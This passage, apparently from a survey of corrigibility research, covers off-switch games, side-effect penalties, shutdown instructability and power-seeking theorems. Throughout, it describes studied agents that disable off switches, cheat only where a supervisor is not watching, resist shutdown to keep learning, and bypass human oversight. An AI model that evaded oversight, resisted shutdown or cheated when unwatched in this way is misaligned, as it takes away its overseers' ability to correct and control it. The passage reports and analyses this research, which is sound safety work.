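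In the side-effect test, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still push it back. Both agents took the shortest route. Both also failed a test that Max Harms and others at MIRI helped design, in which a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor is present. They took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

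In another grid, the agent passes a flask of whisky that gives it 5 points but makes 90% of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of continuing as though it could still walk straight to the goal. The same way of estimating value had kept it away from the off-switch button. When the researchers replaced its update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to avoid the whisky.

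Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither agent had any mechanism for avoiding them, and warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one. The grid tests don't show what a more capable agent would do. Holtman also simulated toy worlds, but his agent knew everything about its world from the start and didn't need to learn. He described the two kinds of simulation as largely complementary.

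### Relative reachability

Nobody can write a list of everything a robot shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to do without one by charging the agent for closing off possibilities. At each step, the penalty compares the situation the agent has produced, *s*, with a baseline *b*, roughly what would have happened if it had done nothing:

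penalty = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the box world has 100 possible states, and the agent can still reach all of them if it does nothing. Pushing the box sideways puts 2 of them permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.02, and pushing it into the corner puts 40 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.40. If the designers multiply the penalties by 100 before subtracting them from the reward, the agent loses 2 points for the sideways push and 40 for the corner, so saving a few steps no longer justifies the corner. An older method, which only checked whether the agent could return to the baseline, can't distinguish the two pushes. The agent can push the box back from the side but ends up standing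 on the wrong side of it, so neither push is exactly reversible and both get the maximum penalty. Under that method, breaking one vase would also get the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

The choice of baseline was just as important. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by following the delayed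 effects of both options.

They also examined how the penalty affects an agent with an off switch, using a test that Alexander Turner of Oregon State University and two colleagues had introduced with attainable utility preservation, a related penalty. With the never-acted baseline, versions that penalized only lost possibilities didn't stop the agent from disabling the switch, because disabling it lets the agent reach more states and those versions don't penalize gains. An agent can therefore avoid breaking vases without being corrigible. Versions that penalized both losses and gains did stop the agent from disabling the switch, but they can also discourage improvements that people want.

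The exact method doesn't work outside gridworlds, because it compares every state with every other, which already means 10,000 pairs in the box example, and needs a simulator to work out the baseline. "Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats while driving.

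### Reading incentives off a diagram

Experiments of this kind find bad incentives one at a time. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, looked for a way to spot them before anyone trains an agent. A causal influence diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility, and others for whatever matters in between, with arrows from causes to effects. For the coffee robot of the opening section, part of it looks like this:

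tape over the switch? → does the switch work? → does the robot keep running? → is the coffee delivered?

The last node, utility, is what the robot gets points for. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. Here such a path runs through the switch, which is a problem for the designers. If the robot fetched coffee equally well whether or not the switch worked, there would be no arrow from the switch towards the coffee, and the robot would have no reason to touch the tape. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is or which way the agent would push, because working those out requires numbers.

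Designers can also use the diagram to work out how to remove the incentive. They can't stop a real robot from being able to reach its switch, but they can choose an objective that evaluates each plan as though the robot's actions had no effect on whether anyone presses it. The diagram of that objective has no arrow from the decision to the press, so the incentive disappears. Utility indifference works this way.

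Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) revised the group's theory in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. They found that the 2019 analysis overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. They defined an incentive to control something separately from an incentive to respond to it, and gave a test on the diagram for each. The results also depend on the diagram being accurate. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives an example in which leaving out a single arrow makes a real incentive to control something disappear from the analysis. A designer who overlooks one of the ways a robot can affect its switch may therefore judge an unsafe robot to be safe.

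Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, used the diagrams to re-examine the interruption results. They considered any case in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, whether because of an overseer, a safety filter or a damaged motor. An agent can get around such a change by altering its environment so that the change has less effect, for instance by disabling the switch. It can also adjust its own behaviour so that it doesn't trigger the overseer.

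Langlois and Everitt compared four learning methods. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the action that was carried out. "Virtual" Sarsa, like Safe-Sarsa, learns from one the agent would have chosen. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep what scores well. Langlois and Everitt also invented an oversight game in which the agent picks a real or simulated task and either does it honestly or cheats. The agent earns 2 points for honest work on the real task and 3 for cheating, compared with 0 and 1 on the simulated task. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points.

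| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | In the oversight game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat on the real task and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to cheat on the real task and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Picks the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Honest in the simulation, cheats on the real task |

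Leike and colleagues had guessed that whether an algorithm interferes with the switch depends on whether it learns from its own current behaviour, like Sarsa, or can learn from any behaviour, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns from its own current behaviour but leaves the switch alone. According to Langlois and Everitt, the difference depends on the exact quantity that the learning rule optimises. Evolution strategies directly optimise total reward, including the effects of interruptions, and they got the most reward in the oversight game by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Q-learning did badly, but Langlois and Everitt thought it was arguably the better agent to have, since the supervisor can see from its failures that something is wrong with the reward.

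Orseau and Armstrong doubted that methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues listed policy gradients, the family that includes A2C, among the methods that are not safely interruptible. AI companies now use policy gradients for much of their reinforcement learning on language models, so the guarantee proved for Q-learning doesn't apply to that training.

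### Shutdown instructability

An obedient agent is not much use if it can talk its overseer out of giving the order. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, took the case of a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might ignore a request to stop by opening a new window, or it might steer the conversation so that the request never comes. They proposed a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

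- **Obedience.** If the human asks the agent to shut down, it does so with certainty, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The agent makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse, on average, than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral level set at 0.

The third part closes a loophole. An agent could make itself so indispensable that a well-informed person would never dare to switch it off.

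Together the three parts guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever carrying on would be worse, and the agent obeys, so it carries on only when that is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent had always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down has an average value of at least 0 for the human.

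Carey and Everitt presented shutdown instructability as a variant of corrigibility, and they preferred it in one respect. Soares and colleagues had required that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which is a condition on its intentions. Shutdown instructability depends on what the agent does and what follows, so a tester doesn't have to look inside the agent. However, it allows some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could still qualify, because a vigilant human would rather let it continue. That agent isn't corrigible by the 2015 definition.

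Carey and Everitt also compared it with an agent that shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone asks. One such agent, a chatbot, tricks its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The outcome is right, but the user has no control, and if the user comes to care about being obeyed, the chatbot will still do the opposite of what it is told. They proved that an agent that is obedient and ensures that people are vigilant doesn't interfere when they change their minds in this way, provided that the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

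Carey and Everitt found that none of the earlier methods they examined, including utility indifference, produced a fully instructable agent without strong assumptions. Their own algorithm does, but it isn't practical yet. It uses the three parts as constraints, and two of them refer to what the human truly values. They pointed out that a designer who could specify those values could simply build an agent to pursue them, and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. They hoped that existing tools would be close enough, with side-effect penalties approximating caution and AI advisers that debate a plan's merits helping people stay vigilant. They also noted that what "shut down" means for a system running an electricity network had received little attention since Soares and colleagues raised the question.

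### Later work and departures

Leike left for OpenAI, and Elizabeth Barnes, a co-author of the 2019 paper on diagrams, went on to found METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Sebastian Farquhar, who had commented on *Human Control*, was among the researchers who stayed in the field at Google DeepMind, as the company is now called. In 2025 he and his colleagues published a training method called MONA. As *Corrigibility Transformation* describes it, the AI considers only its current step and tries to maximise a human's prediction of how valuable that step will be. An agent trained this way has less to gain from a plan whose benefits come many steps later, and disabling an off switch is usually part of such a plan.

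People outside DeepMind have kept using the gridworlds. *Corrigibility Transformation*, from the University of Toronto, includes a version of the off-switch test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), from the SPAR research programme, revisits the suite with agents built on language models.

Interruptibility has also become a recommendation to industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. Its guidance mostly addresses the part that Holtman found missing in 2016. It recommends that developers build the override outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges, and provide intermediate steps, such as slowing or isolating an agent, before ending its run. Because halting a program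 does not reverse what it has already done, the guidance also recommends that whoever controls the agent's environment undo its effects where necessary.

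## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the off-switch game

An agent built on utility indifference has no reason to block its off switch or to keep it working. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a way to give an agent a reason to keep the switch working. A robot that isn't sure what people want can learn something from a person who reaches for the switch, so it may do better with a working switch than without one.

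### Who paid for the center

Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the grant on 29 August 2016. Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center. The other investigators came from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, and included the roboticists Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel.

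Open Philanthropy wanted to turn AI safety into an academic field, and thought philanthropists had commonly used new university centers to help build other fields. It knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI. CHAI would also have the university ties that Open Philanthropy had found lacking at MIRI. The list of possible research topics included inferring what people value from text and video, handling goals that contain vague terms such as "health", and allowing for human inconsistency, but it did not include off switches.

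Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy understood that most of this money was already committed and that he would not announce a center without much more. He estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy granted $1.1 million a year and estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

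Two smaller Open Philanthropy grants followed. One, which Good Ventures dates to November 2019, gave CHAI $200,000 over two years to support graduate students and postdocs. The other gave $705,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired machine learning researchers to work with the center. In January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, to expand research and student training. The three grants made directly to Berkeley total $17.7 million, but they funded all of CHAI's work, and corrigibility was a small part of it.

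Doctoral students did much of the work on the off switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the founding paper, had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. He and his colleagues also thanked CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars. The paper came out three months after CHAI's founding grant, so the group had probably done much of the work with earlier funding. Later doctoral students, including Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Rachel Freedman and Scott Emmons, defended, tested or extended the idea.

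### How the game works

The off-switch game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, *U*. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

The robot's only aim is to get the human as much value as possible. If the human is rational and knows *U*, the action's value to her, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which can't be lower than the average of *U* or lower than 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action might turn out either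 good or bad.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to the human yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, because the human allows the action only if it is worth +10. The robot would therefore give up as much as 6 to repair a broken switch.

The robot's motive for allowing shutdown depends on who presses the switch and why. A lightning strike that turned the robot off would carry no information about *U*, so the robot would protect itself from lightning.

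If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring yields 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. The first term falls as *e* rises because she sometimes blocks a good action, and the second is the loss from sometimes approving a bad one. The error rate the robot will tolerate depends on how sure it already is about the action. The table changes the odds but keeps the two payoffs the same.

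| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | The robot defers if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | No error is small enough |

A robot that no longer trusts the human switches itself off in the first row and goes ahead without her in the others. A robot that is certain of +10 gains nothing by asking even a perfect human, and if she might make a mistake, it does better to bypass her.

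Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For their calculations they assumed that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

σ² × (how steeply the human's approval rises with *U*) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

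The first term is the value of what the robot can learn from her, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of mistakes. They found that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's reliability in each case. The formula 6 − 14*e* is the special case in which she is equally reliable in both.

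Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to defer to the human but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The researchers also acknowledged a limitation that later became central to the dispute. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

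### Carey's counterexamples

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows. The Berkeley group first called these games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow at MIRI who later worked on incentives with Tom Everitt, studied what happens in these games when a programmer makes a mistake. MIRI funded the work and presented it as a response to the Berkeley paper.

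Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave the robot a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A correctly programmed robot follows her recommendation because it reveals θ. However, there is a 10% chance that somebody typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she tells it about θ. In half of these cases, or 5% of the time overall, the true result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, and the human loses on average whatever she recommends.

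Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as one more piece of evidence about θ. Carey then tried a series of repairs:

- **Hard-coding obedience.** The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the other path. She gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a way around the places where the command works, the faulty robot takes it.
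- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot shuts down, and so does the sound one, so the human gets nothing.
- **Utility indifference.** This works if the way around costs the robot a little. If the robot gains a little by going around, for instance by reusing the button's parts, it goes around.

The average loss depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the chance of a typing error were 1%, the game would be worth playing. But the faulty robot would still ignore the human, and an off switch is meant for the rare case in which everything else has failed. Carey wanted a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify rigorously, which would keep working despite serious errors elsewhere. The agent it was attached to would have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. By the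 time he presented the paper at a conference on AI and ethics (Carey 2018), he had moved to Ought, a nonprofit research lab.

The Berkeley researchers largely did not contest the counterexamples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrong models as a subject for future work. Gleave wrote the 2022 post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* with Freedman, and said in a comment on it that, to the best of his knowledge, the inventors of CIRL never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. He added that every method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger, cites Carey for the point that a system can still be incorrigible if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Gleave's reply is a fair defence of CIRL as a way of learning what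 people want, but a weaker defence of the off switch, because people most need the switch when the robot's model is wrong, and the theorem guarantees deference only when the model is sound.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI raised a more general objection, which they called the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI defers because people know something it doesn't, but it could instead keep running, learn what they know, and then have no further reason to defer.

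Suppose an AI has three theories about what people want and thinks them equally likely. Pursuing the right one is worth 100, and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the AI off and work without it, the result is worth 40. Guessing now is worth about 33 on average, so the AI does better to accept shutdown than to guess. But if it can refuse, study people for a while and then pursue the right theory, the result is worth close to 100. So the uncertainty that was meant to make the AI accept shutdown gives it a reason to stay on and learn. A clever enough AI would see this from the start and resist the first attempt to switch it off.

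If one of the three theories is correct, people are better off when the AI refuses, because they get nearly 100 instead of 40. Refusal is dangerous when all three are wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. That colour is the only human preference it cares about, so once it has learned that the colour is red, it has no more use for people's opinions.

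Alexander sent the argument to Russell and published his replies alongside Yudkowsky's answers. Russell's main reply was that the example assumes its conclusion, because an AI could end up certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. In that case the argument amounts to the claim that an AI with a fixed goal won't want people to switch it off, which nobody at CHAI had denied.

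Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to become certain. It stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and then acts on the average of the remaining theories. He expected this average to be far from what people want under any rule for learning human values that anybody can now write down. Nobody would need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, but an AI with an imperfect rule would resist when people tried to correct it.

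Alexander thought the disagreement depends on whether an AI can develop a model of human wishes that no further evidence will correct. Carey's faulty robot shows that it can, because the robot had the right odds for θ but gave no probability to its plus sign being a mistake for a minus. The obvious remedy is to have the AI consider every conceivable goal from the start, but Carey pointed out that nobody can carry out the reasoning this requires, and shortcuts bring back the chance of error.

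The designers also have to write the rule that the AI uses to distinguish what people want from what they do by mistake. Gleave gave the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes.

In one of two further replies, Russell argued that small errors in the list are tolerable. If the AI pursues a goal that gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than they would have been without it. That follows from how he set up the example, but it doesn't establish how often designers' mistakes will be this harmless. A goal that leaves out breathable air might match people's wishes on nearly every choice they normally face and still be fatal when an AI pursues it to the limit.

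He also argued that an AI that is still learning must ask before doing anything that might be harmful, including staying switched on if it is blocking a railway line. He saw no problem with its continuing to watch people if watching is guaranteed to be harmless. This argument works in the original game, where staying on is an action the human can veto. It is less reassuring in a longer game, where the robot may ignore the veto because it expects to gain enough later by doing so.

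Assistance games, like the 2014 shutdown models, are also hard to put into practice, because nobody knows how to write a chosen set of beliefs about human goals into a neural network. Russell noted that this problem applies only to AI based on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, also use old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but thought such programs could pursue clear goals only in settings their programmers fully understood.

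### Longer games

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave tested what happens to the original proof when its assumptions change. They let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left, it has a reason to stay on, do nothing that round, and propose the other action in the next.

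They fixed this by giving the human a third answer, "wait". She can now reject one action without ending the game, so the robot takes an order to shut down to mean that nothing it could propose is worth doing, and it obeys. But this works only if the robot trusts her judgement, and people find long plans much harder to assess than single actions. Breaking the plans into small steps would help, but the robot would then have to ask before picking up each mug or touching each cushion. If asking takes the human's time, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

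Freedman and Gleave were somewhat reassured that when their robots failed, they mostly paused or sought more information and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. A commenter on the post doubted that CIRL was corrigible enough to count. A CIRL agent lets people correct its beliefs about its goal, but not the rule by which it forms those beliefs. Rohin Shah, who had led a CHAI paper on the advantages of assistance games, commented that he had never considered shutdown one of those advantages, since the best strategies in these games would tend to avoid being shut down.

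### When each side sees only part of the situation

All of these versions assume the human knows at least as much as the robot about the decision. CHAI dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Emmons and Russell. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that deletes files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Each combination is equally likely.

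| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and the two have exactly the same goal.

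It does so partly because asking reveals information. If the assistant asks only about modern code, the user can infer from the question which kind of code it has. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if its observations add nothing to what the user already knows, and never needs to defer if her observations add nothing to what it already knows. Between these extremes, extra information has unpredictable effects. In one variant, the assistant always asks a user who sees only the first digit of the version number, but stops asking about one of the two kinds of code when she can see the whole number. Letting the two communicate slightly more can also make the assistant defer less, although it could always defer if it could tell the user everything it knows.

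These results weaken a natural defence of the original game, that a robot would defer more to better-informed overseers. In the file example, the assistant's independence is harmless because it gets the user more of what she wants. But Garber and colleagues pointed out that the payoff in the model may not capture everything people care about. Their game also lasts only one round and has no penalty for asking. They left open how often their awkward cases arise in practice.

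### After the Berkeley papers

By the time this version appeared in a large AI conference's proceedings in 2025, most of the original group had taken on work elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell joined the MIT faculty in 2021. Abbeel went to Amazon in 2024, and Dragan left to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, where Shah also works. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute. Russell still runs CHAI, whose five-year 2021 renewal was due to end around the start of 2026. Researchers at other universities wrote the next extensions of the off-switch game.

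In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University kept the off-switch game but dropped the idea that deference should emerge from uncertainty. The paper gives the assistant five goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. In the one-round game, such an assistant always waits, regardless of how much each side knows. In the file example, it accepts an average of 1 when 1.75 was available. Nayebi also extended the guarantee to longer games and to goals that the system has learned imperfectly, with a limit on how often it fails. Unlike the Berkeley theorem, this approach doesn't depend on a rational human, but the difficulty becomes teaching a system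 what counts as deference or truth.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) stayed closer to the original idea in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Both work at Princeton, and Jaime Fernández Fisac took his doctorate at Berkeley. Their game has no off switch. A robot and a human take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the human knows which. Suppose she wants shape A, which requires the next block to go at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. A robot that reads her move literally assumes she would certainly put the block at the side if she wanted A, and would do so half the time if she wanted B. Seeing it there doubles the robot's odds for A. If the robot started out 75% sure of B, those odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, so it still considers B more likely and completes the wrong shape, whatever she does with her one move.

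The remedy is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted B, she would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, in games where every goal has some move that can single it out in this way, the human can steer the robot to any of the goals, whatever the robot believed at first. She can still steer it only to goals that its designers included.

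## Independent researchers on impact and power-seeking, funded by small grants

Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had changed advisers so that he could work on AI safety, and had interned at CHAI in 2018. He supported himself by teaching, and in early 2019 he asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for one or more terms of research so that he could teach less. He proposed to study "mild optimization and corrigibility", two topics from a MIRI research agenda. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without taking it to extremes. The fund gave him $30,000.

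Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, published his reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). He liked that Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them publicly, started on open problems long before he finished studying, and posted his ideas early so that people could criticise them.

Habryka had much less faith in research on impact measures, which he thought was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the main problems of alignment. He also worried that a grant might draw attention away from better approaches. He went ahead because researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and wrote that he would probably have refused the grant or made it smaller without their endorsement. He asked readers not to take the money as an endorsement of Turner's research direction.

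### Attainable utility preservation

In his application, Turner described the kind of agent he wanted, a paperclip maximiser that would stop after a few thousand paperclips. He based his method, attainable utility preservation, on the observation that a bomb in a city matters because it ruins people's plans, but hardly matters to anyone in an empty desert. The method measures how well an agent can still pursue other goals, whereas DeepMind's relative reachability counts the situations the agent can still get to.

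The designer gives the agent some side goals, which it never has to pursue. For each possible action, the agent works out how much it could go on to earn from a side goal after taking the action, and how much after doing nothing. It then pays for the difference:

score = reward − λ × |side-goal value after acting − side-goal value after doing nothing|

Suppose an action earns 3 but changes the value of a side goal from 5 to 9. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, the action scores 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. A harmless action that earns 2 and leaves the side goal at 5 scores 2, so the agent prefers it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the full version in gridworlds in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). That version adds up the changes for all the side goals and divides the sum by the goals' total value if the agent does nothing. Here the penalty would be 4/5, so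 the designer would need a λ of 2.5 to get the same scores.

The side goals can be random. In one test, the agent had to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner. Five randomly generated goals were enough to make it do this, although none of them was about crates. Different goals tend to depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few of them usually preserves its ability to achieve others.

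The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would let the agent disable its off switch for free.

Even a penalty on gains can fail if the robot looks only one step ahead. Suppose its one side goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step, with each later point counting for 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is worth 250. The robot has two steps to disable the switch. The side goal is worth 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, so the penalty for disabling the switch is tiny. To fix this, Turner and colleagues had the robot simulate doing nothing for several more steps in both cases. By then the robot is still running if it disabled the switch and off if it didn't, so the difference is large.

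An agent with an accurate model of its world, looking nine steps ahead, passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, but an agent that learned without a model disabled the off switch. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test and the test with a vase on a conveyor belt. The team expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and also penalised gains, so the results are stronger evidence for those two design choices than for random side goals.

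An agent that passed the off-switch test also did no work, because it could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. In general, the designer has to find a λ that allows useful actions and still prevents harmful ones. In these tests, finishing the task earned 1 point but ended the episode. That made every side goal unreachable and brought a penalty of λ points, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

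Turner later got similar caution from a single random side goal in a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the agent had to destroy red patterns and leave green ones alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the same form of penalty, but it allows other ways of scoring an action and adjusts λ while the system runs to limit how often bad outcomes happen in the long run.

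### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Turner's second project was to prove the claim behind the coffee robot, that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved this for idealised agents. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three places: switched off, in room A or in room B. The agent's goal is to maximize its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its final place matters. The three places earn 1, 2 and 3 points per step, in one of six possible orders. Being switched off earns the most in two of those orders, so staying on is best in the other four. With 999 rooms and a different reward for every place, staying on would be best in 999 of every 1,000 possible orders.

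The theorem extends this to any set of rewards. In any order where shutdown is best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A makes room A best. Each order that favours shutdown has its own partner of this kind, so these orders can never outnumber the ones that favour staying on. If there is at least one more room, they are outnumbered for some sets of rewards. This is the sense in which the paper claims that "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

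The paper also defines power as the average amount an agent could earn from a given position across many possible goals. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets ½ on average, one that can choose between two places gets ⅔, and one that can choose among three gets ¾. But the best action doesn't always lead to more power. In one of the paper's examples, with random rewards, the action that gains more power is best only a third of the time.

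The argument applies to Pac-Man even if the usual scoring is replaced and only the maze and ghosts stay the same. If going left means immediate death, going right is best under most scoring rules, because a living player can reach thousands of other endings.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe, and the options must be similar enough for the swap to work. For the shutdown result, the agent must also weigh the distant future as heavily as the present. The proofs don't show that an agent with more power will take it away from people, and Turner and colleagues warned that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

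"Most" also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards rather than assigning them at random. In the example above, a designer could give the reward of 3 to being switched off. But, as with the coffee robot, an agent with a large enough reward for shutdown will try to bring it about. So the theorem is good evidence that shutdown needs special treatment in the design, but weaker evidence that designers will get it wrong. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, concluded that results of this kind don't establish what the argument for an existential catastrophe needs.

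### Turner's doubts and a larger grant

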